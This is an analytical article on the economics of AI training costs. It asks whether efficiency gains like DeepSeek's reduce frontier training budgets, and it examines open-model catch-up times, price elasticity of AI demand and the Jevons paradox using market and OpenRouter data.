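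Although the market recovered quickly, the investors who sold may have reacted sensibly to what they knew on 27 January. They may then have changed their minds when large technology companies confirmed their spending plans in the following weeks.

### What a share price can say about training costs

In principle, a share is worth all the money it will pay its owner in future, discounted for delay and risk. In the simplest version, with steady growth:

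price = next year's payment ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If the discount rate is 2 percentage points above the growth rate, the share costs 50 times next year's payment. If the gap widens to 2.4 points, the share costs about 42 times that payment, or 17% less. Nvidia's price could therefore have fallen 17% because investors lowered their forecast of its long-run growth by 0.4 points a year, or because they kept their forecast but demanded an extra 0.4 points of annual return for risk. The Bank for International Settlements (2025), in *Markets caught in cross-currents*, attributed the market's nervousness in late January to investors' reduced appetite for risk over AI. The 17% fall could also mean that investors saw a one-in-five chance of Nvidia losing 85% of its value and otherwise expected no change.

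Nvidia's share price also depends on expected profits from all the chips its customers buy, for experiments and for serving users as well as for final training runs. Cottier and colleagues had forecast that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by 2027, and Nvidia lost more than 500 times that amount in market value in a day. Even ten such runs a year would account for only a small part of the sales that investors were counting on. Investors could have valued Nvidia less because they expected serving users to become cheaper, while still expecting the largest training runs to become more expensive.

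The fall is good evidence that many investors suddenly doubted the demand for computing, but very weak evidence about the cost of future frontier training runs, because most sellers had no inside knowledge of what developers planned to train. The companies that did know, including Meta and Microsoft, were due to report earnings later that week.

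## Do efficiency gains undermine forecasts of costlier runs?

In early 2025 many people took DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that forecasts of billion-dollar training runs were wrong. Some thought good models would soon be so cheap that nobody would need such a run. Others expected rivals to copy each frontier model before its developer had earned back the cost. Researchers have also argued that extra compute improves models less and less. If so, developers may eventually keep their savings instead of spending them on larger runs.

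### Is good enough enough?

The market research firm IDC saw signs that the industry would soon turn from massive general-purpose models to smaller ones tuned for particular uses, according to RCR Wireless' *Dubious DeepSeek debut dings AI infrastructure drive*. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) said that DeepSeek appeared to have disproved Sam Altman's assumption that massive computing power is the only route to artificial general intelligence. Rob Biederman of the investment firm Asymmetric Capital Partners told Fortune (2025) that, regardless of DeepSeek, he thought most American technology companies had raised too much money.

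This argument assumes that the cost of reaching a given capability will keep falling quickly, and that developers and customers will be content with that capability.

The evidence for falling costs is strong. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Ho and colleagues found a much lower rate, but their estimate covers earlier years and only pretraining. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several recent models and scored them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

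| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, released less than five months after Grok 4, scored within a point of it with less than a hundredth of the compute. But Grok 4 was probably inefficient, since GPT-5 beat it with about an eighth of the compute, so GPT-5 is the fairer comparison. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

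There is much less evidence that people will settle for a fixed level of capability. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he and many others still paid for the most intelligent model, and that the best closed models (those whose parameters are secret) kept making more valuable tasks possible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person up to eight hours, but only closed ones could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. So a cheap model does become good enough for any particular task, but customers then find longer tasks to hand over.

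Someone who needs only last year's capability can usually download a model and has no reason to train one. But the forecasts are about leading developers' largest training runs, and the falling costs may depend on those runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it may be hard to improve software quickly without larger runs, because some methods work well only at large scale.

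### Amodei's reply

In his essay on export controls, Amodei replied to the sceptics that developers put their efficiency savings into smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial resources", because a more intelligent model is worth so much. He expected both American and Chinese laboratories to use DeepSeek's methods in training runs costing billions of dollars, which would produce better models than the laboratories had planned, but would not cost less.

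Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains that a better method can make a very large run more attractive, because the same money now buys a better model. The method has to work at the largest scale, which Epoch AI expected of V3's main innovations, including its load balancing and multi-head latent attention. Distillation is different because it mostly helps developers reach a level that others have already reached.

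Epoch AI also points out that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold while methods were improving about threefold a year. Efficiency gains therefore do not always reduce spending, but they may not have caused this increase, because investors' growing confidence in AI could have raised spending in spite of them.

Amodei's essay makes two different claims about efficiency gains. One is that they cause companies "to spend more, not less", and the other is that companies get smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend". Either would weaken the sceptics' case, but only the first implies that DeepSeek's methods should raise the forecasts.

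### What the dispute turns on

A small model shows when each claim would be true. It is only an illustration. Suppose a laboratory chooses its spending on a training run, S, to maximise

V × q(eS) − S

Here e is efficiency, so eS is effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The function q gives the model's quality, and V is the dollar value of each unit of quality to the laboratory. The laboratory increases its budget until one more dollar of spending adds only one dollar of value. In the next table, its best budget is $100 million before efficiency rises fourfold.

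| How quality depends on effective compute | Best S | Best budget after the gain | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root: q = (eS)<sup>1/2</sup> | V<sup>2</sup>e ÷ 4 | $400 million | 16-fold |
| Logarithm: q = ln(eS) | V | $100 million | 4-fold |
| Ceiling: q = 1 − (eS)<sup>−1/2</sup> | (V ÷ 2)<sup>2/3</sup> ÷ e<sup>1/3</sup> | $63 million | 2.5-fold |
| Fixed target: only eS = T matters | T ÷ e | $25 million | none |

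If quality grows with the square root of spending, a fourfold efficiency gain doubles the quality that each additional dollar buys, so the laboratory spends more. If quality grows with the logarithm of spending, the gain adds the same amount of quality at any budget. An additional dollar then buys no more than it did before, so the budget stays the same. Near a ceiling, there is less quality left to gain, so the laboratory spends part of the saving on a better model and keeps the rest. A laboratory with a fixed quality target keeps the whole saving.

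In Amodei's made-up example, each tenfold increase in cost solves another 20% of coding tasks, so the share solved grows with the logarithm of cost and reaches 100% at $10 billion. If every task were worth the same, better efficiency would not change the best budget. Efficiency gains can raise spending only if the hard tasks are worth more than the easy ones. Amodei thinks they are, and compares a tenfold increase to the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's.

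Altman has made a stronger claim, that "the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) quotes this and remarks that he has a clear agenda. But the mathematics is simple. If intelligence rises with the logarithm of compute, and its value rises exponentially with intelligence, then value grows as a power of compute, as in the square-root row.

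Funding can also limit what a laboratory spends. A laboratory that wants to spend more than its investors will provide spends everything it has, so a moderate change in efficiency does not change its budget.

### Are returns to scale shrinking?

The best case for a ceiling comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year), but the leader also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. The two models' quality follows a scaling law for loss, the average error when a model predicts text:

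loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup>

C is effective compute in FLOP, and no amount of it brings the loss below 1.7. If both developers start with $1,000, the leader's advantage in loss grows to 0.20 after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million, and its loss is only 0.09 lower than that of the developer still spending $1,000. Gundlach and colleagues wrote more about competition than budgets, but a developer that gets so little improvement from extra spending has a good reason to keep its savings rather than spend them on training.

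The timing is uncertain, since with an older scaling law the leader's advantage peaks only after about ten years. The evidence from real models was also mixed. The best models sold at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best models overall, but when Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubted whether their results would hold for reinforcement learning, where a model no longer just imitates a fixed body of text.

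A bigger difficulty is that nobody wants a lower loss for its own sake. The same three researchers and two colleagues took this up a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap between the leader and the meek developer always closes on a measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

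They give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, cheap models eventually become as good as expensive ones for this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and task length has no upper limit, so the most expensive models stay ahead.

Accuracy gains can also look different when measured by error rate. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but removes nine errors in ten. By Fogelson and colleagues' calculation, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The logarithmic row of the illustration fits a customer who values every halving equally, and the ceiling row fits one who cares about accuracy in percentage points. Task length behaves more like the square root. Benchmark scores alone therefore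 cannot show whether returns are shrinking in the sense that matters for budgets, because that depends on what customers will pay for.

### A fuller model of the best budget

Hao and Merrill work out the most profitable training run in more detail. They assume a developer chooses the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of tokens to sell. Customers pay more per token for a better model, and the parameter γ determines how quickly that effect fades as quality improves. The price rises in proportion to quality at γ = −1, rises with the logarithm of quality at γ = 0, and approaches a ceiling at positive values.

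Their main results are upper limits. If compute is the only constraint and γ = 0, the best training budget grows at most in proportion to hardware efficiency (FLOP per dollar). These limits are loose, as Hao and Merrill acknowledge. Solving their profit equation directly gives a sharper answer when the cost of serving each token is small compared with its price:

best training budget ∝ f(q) × q<sup>−γ</sup>

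Here ∝ means "is proportional to", q is quality, and f(q) is the part of the price that depends on quality. Cheaper hardware raises the best q. The training budget then rises if γ is negative and rises very slowly if γ = 0. If f(q) has a ceiling, the budget rises until f(q) reaches half that ceiling, then falls. This model includes sales and prices, but its results follow much the same pattern as the simple illustration.

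Hao and Merrill also compared their limits with actual growth. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, above their limit of 4.1-fold at γ = 0. They concluded that developers were spending too much unless γ was below about −0.77, which would mean that customers' willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality. But the fivefold figure is growth in FLOP, while the limit applies to dollars. Dividing the fivefold figure by their estimate of hardware improvement, 1.37-fold a year, gives about 3.6-fold growth in dollars, and Cottier and colleagues measured 2.4-fold. Both are below 4.1-fold, so the comparison is not evidence of overspending. Developers could still be overspending, because the best budget could be far below this loose upper limit.

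Hao and Merrill's second case, in which the developer runs out of training text, supports the sceptics more. Cheaper chips don't provide more text, so the best budget falls in proportion as hardware efficiency rises, just as it does with a fixed target. How much this matters depends on whether developers can find other uses for compute. Reinforcement learning is one, because a model can generate its own practice answers. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to increase spending on that stage to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

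### What the forecasts already contained

Cottier and colleagues based their forecast on dollar costs from 2016 to 2023. Methods and chips improved throughout those years, and developers decided each year what to do with the savings, so the 2.4-fold growth already reflects both the improvements and those decisions. Extrapolating that trend therefore assumes that efficiency will keep improving at about the old rate and that developers will respond as before. Amodei made a similar point about DeepSeek's releases, which he placed on a cost curve "that has always been factored into these calculations".

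Only an unexpected change in efficiency is news to such a forecast. V3's cost was probably within a factor of two of the trend, so suppose that efficiency turned out twice as high as expected. In the illustration, the forecast of $1.1 billion for the start of 2027 would become:

- $2.2 billion with the square root
- $1.1 billion with the logarithm
- about $0.9 billion with the ceiling
- $0.55 billion with a fixed target

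Even the last of these would delay the trend by less than ten months. A lasting acceleration in efficiency gains would matter more. If efficiency grew eightfold a year instead of fourfold for two years, it would end up four times higher than expected, and the fixed-target forecast would drop to about $275 million. One cheap model in December 2024 was weak evidence of such an acceleration.

This reasoning shows only that the usual kind of efficiency gain doesn't undermine the forecast. Spending could still fall if V fell, that is, if developers earned less from a better model.

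### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Copying could have that effect. In Chief Investment Officer's *China's DeepSeek Puts a Question Mark on AI Spending*, the investor Drayton D'Silva of Tower Hills Capital said DeepSeek's success threatened OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling access to their own models. He expected Microsoft and Meta to benefit because they could distribute cheap models to their existing customers. Lambert predicted in his early analysis of V3 for Interconnects that many teams would reproduce OpenAI's reasoning models at a tenth of the cost, simply because they now knew it was possible. The estimate that Kimi K2.5 used an eleventh of GPT-5's compute suggests he was about right.

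By August 2026, a common worry was that if open-weight models, which anyone can download, stayed close to the best closed ones at a fraction of the price, models would become a commodity and their developers' profit margins would collapse. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) examines this worry for SemiAnalysis.

Most researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by looking backwards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the day a closed model on public sale first scored as high. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, does the same for 18 benchmarks, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks, whose questions developers can see, from private ones.

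| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agents' work, such as coding and research | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
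| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Sources disagree about whether open models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that V3 was 9.8 months behind on release and that the best open models of mid-2026 were only 2 to 3.5 months behind. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models caught up twice as fast with each new generation, though their figures support this only roughly. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months in one case and 6 in another to match the first strong agents. *How far behind are open models?* found instead that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average gap at three months.

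The choice of test explains some of this. Developers can train their models on problems similar to those in public benchmarks, which would make followers look closer than they are. The longer lag on private tests could be exaggerated too, because outside companies often run the open models for these tests and may not run them perfectly. A single index can also mislead, as Dborin showed. A straight line through one index reached a lag of zero on 3 December 2026, but the average lag over all 18 benchmarks had hardly changed in two years. On that date, Raschka's measure, based on another index from the same company, still showed a lag of three months.

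Followers trail the leading models by about four or five months, with no clear trend since R1. The lag is probably longer on work less like the benchmarks. Raschka counts 130 days between o1-preview and R1, so followers were already this fast when the markets fell.

### Can the leader still recover its costs?

In the illustration, V is roughly what a better model earns each month multiplied by the number of months before rivals match it. If rivals catch up twice as fast and nothing else changes, V halves. Combined with the fourfold efficiency gain, this lowers the best budget from $100 million to $50 million with the logarithm and $40 million with the ceiling. With the square root, it stays at $100 million because halving V cancels the effect of the efficiency gain.

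Faster copying can therefore hold budgets down even if Amodei is right that better models are worth far more. Efficiency gains can also speed up copying, since followers use the same improved methods and can also distil from the leader. This is the sceptics' best remaining argument. The past trend in spending doesn't refute it, and neither does Hao and Merrill's model, which assumes a monopolist developer with no rivals to copy it.

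The argument also holds only if customers leave once a cheaper model is nearly as good. Mozilla lists an open model that scores two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index and is sold at 30% of the price. Many customers do choose such models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. Yet they also estimate that Anthropic had added more than $65 billion of annualised revenue since May 2025. They still preferred Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around its model, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

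Amodei had told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that 80% to 90% of a rival model's commercial importance came from its strength, and that free weights made little difference because somebody still has to pay to run the model. He had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's later growth fits his view better than D'Silva's. V rose because each month of advantage became worth far more, even though the number of months did not increase.

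By a rough calculation, a developer earning $65 billion a year would take in about $22 billion during a four-month lead. If final runs take about a tenth of research computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a developer with a $1 billion final run might spend $10 billion on research computing in total. It could cover that before open models caught up if it had a little under half of its revenue left after paying to serve its users. It would also have to pay salaries. But customers don't all leave as soon as a cheaper model catches up, and much of the research is useful for later models.

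OpenAI and Anthropic, however, compete more closely with each other than with open models. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, they released a new model every 51 days on average between late 2025 and August 2026, so each may have the best model for only a few weeks. Anthropic's sales figures also measure revenue, not profit, so they don't prove that any particular run earned back its cost.

A smaller company with a tenth of the revenue would bring in about $2 billion in four months, far too little to pay for the same research. Fast copying may therefore reduce the number of companies that can afford a frontier run before it reduces the cost of the largest run.

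## Does cheaper compute lead to more spending, as Jevons said of coal?

A developer's training budget also depends on how much AI its customers buy. When Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, several people in the industry argued that cheaper AI would increase use so much that demand for chips would rise. They called this the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument about coal.

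### What Jevons argued

By Jevons's time, engineers had made steam engines far more efficient, yet Britain's demand for coal kept growing. In *The Coal Question*, he argued that the efficiency was helping to drive the demand. He called it "a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it, and added that "the very contrary is the truth", as quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025). More efficient engines made power cheaper, so people found more uses for them.

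Economists now treat Jevons's case as the extreme form of the rebound effect, the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. Suppose engines come to need half as much coal for the same work. If the amount of work stays the same, coal use halves. If the work grows by 50%, coal use falls by only a quarter, so half of the saving is lost, which is a partial rebound. If the work triples, coal use ends up 50% higher than before, an outcome economists call backfire. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, identify backfire as the case Jevons originally described.

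Partial rebounds are much more common for energy today. According to Epoch AI, most empirical studies find that total energy use falls when efficiency improves, and economists widely dispute whether the paradox applies to modern energy markets. Better fuel economy in cars has tended to save fuel. Water is a partial exception, because people have often consumed more of it as they used it more efficiently.

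*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the amount of computation in the world's data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Each unit of computation therefore needed about a sixth as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010, but growth in use roughly cancelled the saving.

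Spending on computers followed Jevons's pattern for about forty years and then stopped following it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of GDP rose from a negligible level in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 but has declined since then, possibly because most customers already had the machines they wanted.

### Who applied it to DeepSeek

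Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the comparison famous on the day of the market fall. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. The next day, three Bank of America analysts also cited the paradox in a note to clients, Fortune (2025) reported. They expected companies to adopt AI faster as it became smarter and cheaper.

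Nadella had a commercial interest in this view, because Microsoft rents out computing power and had invested in OpenAI. Microsoft was also about to report its earnings, and investors were expected to ask whether its AI spending still made sense. He was just as cheerful around the earnings call two days later, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks the DeepSeek drama is ‘all good news’* (Dyos, 2025). But Microsoft also sells software that runs on AI models, so cheap models could have helped it even if the world had needed fewer chips.

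The Kent Clark Center pointed out that large technology companies liked the Jevons paradox because their share prices depended on strong growth in AI, and the paradox gave a reason to expect that growth even as prices fell. The center thought the large rise in demand this required was questionable at best, and warned that DeepSeek might also make the market more competitive. More competition could reduce a company's earnings even if it sold far more. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also considered the paradox "overhyped", but closer to reality than the fear that the industry had built too much capacity.

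Nadella and the Bank of America analysts predicted that people would use more AI. People use more of almost any product when its price falls, and the increase may offset only part of the savings from greater efficiency. The Jevons paradox holds only if use grows by more than efficiency does.

### When does total compute rise?

How much use grows depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it E. Suppose a better method lets each chip do e times as much AI work, and competition forces sellers to pass the whole saving on to customers. Then:

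- price of a unit of AI work: falls to 1/e of the old price
- amount of AI work that customers buy: grows by a factor of e<sup>E</sup>
- compute needed for each unit of work: falls to 1/e
- total compute = e<sup>E</sup> × 1/e = e<sup>E − 1</sup> times the old amount

Total compute rises if E is above 1 and falls if E is below 1. The next table shows the results of a fourfold efficiency gain.

| Price elasticity | AI work bought | Total compute |
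|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | Falls by half |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times as much | Falls by a third |
| 1 | 4 times as much | No change |
| 1.1 | 4.6 times as much | Rises by about 15% |
| 2 | 16 times as much | 4 times as much |

Under these assumptions, the price equals the cost of the chips, so customers' total spending changes by the same factor as compute. The formula also assumes that E stays the same over a large fall in price and that sellers keep none of the saving. If sellers halved the price after a fourfold gain and kept the rest as profit, compute would rise only if E were above 2.

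### Estimates of demand

Nobody has cleanly measured E for AI as a whole. The closest estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay by the token to use models from many companies.

The best-designed estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which used data on how many tokens customers bought each day from each company hosting a given model. A simple comparison of prices and quantities gave an elasticity of 0.55. But good models are both more expensive and more popular, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. To correct for this, the researchers compared companies that sold access to the same open model at different prices. The elasticity rose to 1.08, and to 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

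The standard error of the last figure is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Demirer and colleagues called the estimates preliminary and saw "limited scope" for the paradox in the short run. Three of the four researchers held positions at Microsoft or Amazon, which sell cloud computing and would have preferred a different conclusion. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, does not include the elasticity.

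An elasticity above 1 measured by comparing hosts doesn't necessarily support the paradox, because much of the response to one host's price comes from customers who switch between hosts. Suppose ten companies host the same model and the elasticity of total use is 0.5. One of them cuts its price by 10%. Its customers use 5% more, and customers who leave the other nine hosts add another 6%. A researcher who compares the hosts would measure an elasticity of 1.1. If all ten had made the same cut, nobody would have had a reason to switch, and total use would have risen by only 5%.

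OpenRouter's software adds to the problem. Customers can let it choose a host, and it favours those with low prices, so some of the measured response to price comes from the software rather than from buyers. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the elasticity for the whole market must be substantially smaller than their figure, which would put it below 1.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) compared usage with effective cost across models, using records of more than 100 trillion tokens. It found demand inelastic overall (E below 1), with some evidence of the Jevons paradox among very cheap models. The team came from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both gain when AI use grows. The models differ in quality, which probably hides some of the response to price.

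DeepSeek sold V3 and R1 at about a tenth of its rivals' prices, so their releases might have provided a natural experiment. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tried to use them as one by looking for a change in the relative prices of expensive and cheap models over the eight weeks from 20 January 2025. But other developers hardly changed their prices. The same calculation gave similar results for all the other eight-week periods in their data, which shows that it was not detecting anything specific to DeepSeek.

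The remaining estimate, an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model, comes from comparing different models and adjusting for capability, speed and other features. This is probably too low for a single model, because a seller facing that elasticity could raise its price, lose relatively few customers and earn more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expensive models may have advantages the data do not capture, which would bias the estimate downwards.

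Cloud computing is another comparison, since it is also computing power sold by the hour. Hull and Sattath collected three estimates of its elasticity of demand, though none measures demand for AI. The estimate for Amazon's early cloud service was 1.2 in 2013. The two more recent estimates are lower, at 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of rented machines and about 0.5 in a market where customers could choose between standard rentals and cheaper spare capacity. Customers may have become less sensitive to price as the market matured, but the studies also used different methods.

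### The price cuts of July 2026

OpenAI provided a better test on 30 July 2026, when it cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI credited a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had used to improve the efficiency of the software that runs its models. Jevons had this situation in mind, in which greater efficiency leads to a lower price.

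OpenRouter's customers were already getting a temporary 50% discount on both models, from 27 July to 14 August. With the list-price cuts on top, they paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with daily use in the previous 19 days.

| Model | Price cut from 30 July | Daily tokens | Implied elasticity | Implied spending |
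|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.1 | 1.4 times as much |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 1.9 | 2.2 times as much |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 1.1 times as many | – | – |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and are slightly rough because the cuts were only 50% for the first three days. OpenAI had launched all three models on 9 July, so developers were still starting to use them. But Sol's use rose only a little, so this probably explains little of the growth. Sol's use also jumped when OpenRouter's customers got a 50% discount on it from 17 August.

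These elasticities are above 1, but they have the same weakness as the comparison between hosts. Luna and Terra's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models and the rest from OpenAI's other models. Someone who moves a task from another company's model to Luna adds to Luna's tokens without doing more work with AI. Shares always add up to 100%, so they cannot show how much the discount increased total use.

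The same caution applies to OpenAI's revenue. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that revenue from business customers had grown 32% between June and July, but Fortune (2026) attributed this to a larger market share. The list-price cuts also came when July was nearly over.

When the temporary discount ended on 15 August, the price of both models doubled for OpenRouter's customers, though Luna still cost 80% less than at launch. Only 32% of the customers who had used the models during the discount used either one over the next six days. Yet the two models together averaged 1.38 times as many tokens a day as during the discount, so the customers who stayed must have been large ones whose use was still growing. Six days is a short period, but the growth suggests that customers take time to respond fully to a low price.

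### Why the long run may differ

Developers need time to test a model, write software around it and sell the result. Demirer and colleagues point out that short-run figures can leave out this delayed growth in use. A change in price from one day to the next may hardly affect total use, even if several years of falling prices lead companies to use AI for work they would not have considered at the old price. Coal demand also grew through new uses, which took decades to appear.

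Some people expect demand for AI to be unusually elastic in the long run. Epoch AI argues that AI could substitute for human labour, which accounts for about 60% of American GDP, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6% of GDP. If AI could do any job, companies might move much of their wage bill to compute, and spending on compute could grow a hundredfold. But if AI stopped improving at the level of chatbots, demand would eventually level off, and a method that halved the cost of running a model would mostly reduce the number of chips in use.

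Wiesner and colleagues argue that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit, because more computation keeps giving better answers. But for many tasks, a better answer is not worth its price to the customer. The argument is strongest for research and other open-ended work, where a better result can be worth a very high price.

### A hundredfold increase in tokens

Total use grew enormously after R1. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026, a 109-fold increase in 18 months. The share of tokens going to closed models from the four largest American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew almost fortyfold. By October 2026 the weekly total had reached 164 trillion, according to Zhang and colleagues.

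Taboga calls the growth in AI use and chip demand after R1 "Jevons paradox in practice". But the growth is an example of the paradox only if people used more compute because AI became more efficient, and they may have used more for other reasons.

Economists describe this with a demand curve, which shows how much customers would buy at each price if nothing else changed. A price cut moves customers along the curve, while a better model shifts the whole curve, so that they buy more at the same price. Elasticity measures only the movement along the curve.

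The size of the price falls gives a rough way to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues find that the average price paid per token fell by 17% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. The price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year.

| Measure of price | Fall over 18 months at that rate | Elasticity needed for 109-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid per token | 24% | 17 |
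| Price of a given capability | 84% | 2.5 |

An elasticity of 17 is implausibly high. Even 2.5 is more than twice the best estimate for a single host, and switching already inflates that estimate. With an elasticity of 1.1, the 84% fall in price would explain a 7.7-fold increase in tokens, leaving a factor of 14 unexplained. With an elasticity of 0.7, that factor would be about 30.

Better models probably explain much of the remainder. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly constant during 2025, while the models in use became much more capable. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, also use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a single question. Zhang and colleagues report that coding and general-purpose agents were OpenRouter's largest applications by 2026.

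Agents also explain the timing of traffic growth better than DeepSeek does. Traffic grew 14-fold in the year after R1 and then even faster, almost eightfold in six months. If R1's low price had been the main cause, growth should have slowed as customers finished adjusting to it.

OpenRouter could also have grown by attracting customers who used to buy directly from developers. Zhang and colleagues compared OpenRouter's token volume with the total Google reported for all its products and found that OpenRouter's had grown no faster. The marketplace is still unrepresentative, because its customers can switch easily and large companies with private contracts mostly buy elsewhere.

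A contrast between two model launches suggests that cheap models bring in new work. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the tokens it gained came almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model much less capable than the frontier models, other models lost little traffic and total traffic grew. Demirer and colleagues, who studied both launches, caution that other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

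Efficiency can also shift the demand curve, since developers may use their savings to train better models, as Amodei argued. An elasticity estimate does not measure this shift, so a broader version of Jevons's argument, in which efficiency leads to better models and better models lead to more use, could be right even if E is below 1. This version is much harder to test, because bigger budgets and more chips were also improving the models.

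Total compute almost certainly rose. Token counts are an imperfect measure of it, because a small model uses far less compute per token than a large one. But even if compute per token had fallen as fast as the price of a given capability, 109 times as many tokens would have needed about 17 times as much compute. Use grew as Jevons would have predicted, though most of the growth probably had causes other than lower prices.

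### Did R1 make chips more expensive to rent?

Chip rental prices are more direct evidence on this question than token counts. If DeepSeek's methods had reduced demand for computing, the price of renting an H100 should have fallen. But on 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares fell, Patel and colleagues described H100 prices as "soaring". They wrote that demand created by DeepSeek's models had already affected the prices of both the H100 and its successor, the H200.

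The higher rental price is evidence that efficient models don't immediately leave chips idle. It is weaker evidence for Jevons' paradox, because rental prices can also rise when existing work moves onto rented chips. R1's users could run it on rented chips, whereas OpenAI's customers use chips that OpenAI has already secured. A company that switched from o1 to its own copy of R1 would have added to rental demand even if it used less computing than before. Many companies were also just trying R1 out eleven days after its release.

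Higher chip rental prices would also limit the rebound. The formula assumes a constant price per chip-hour. If a chip shortage raises that price, AI work becomes cheaper by less than the efficiency gain, and customers buy less of it than the formula predicts.

### From more use to costlier training runs

Jevons was writing about the total amount of coal a country burned. The equivalent for AI is the total compute used for everything, including answering users, whereas the forecasts that DeepSeek seemed to cast doubt on are about the cost of a single training run. Just as Britain could burn more coal without building a bigger steam engine, the world could use ten times as much AI compute because ten times as many people used a model that cost no more to train.

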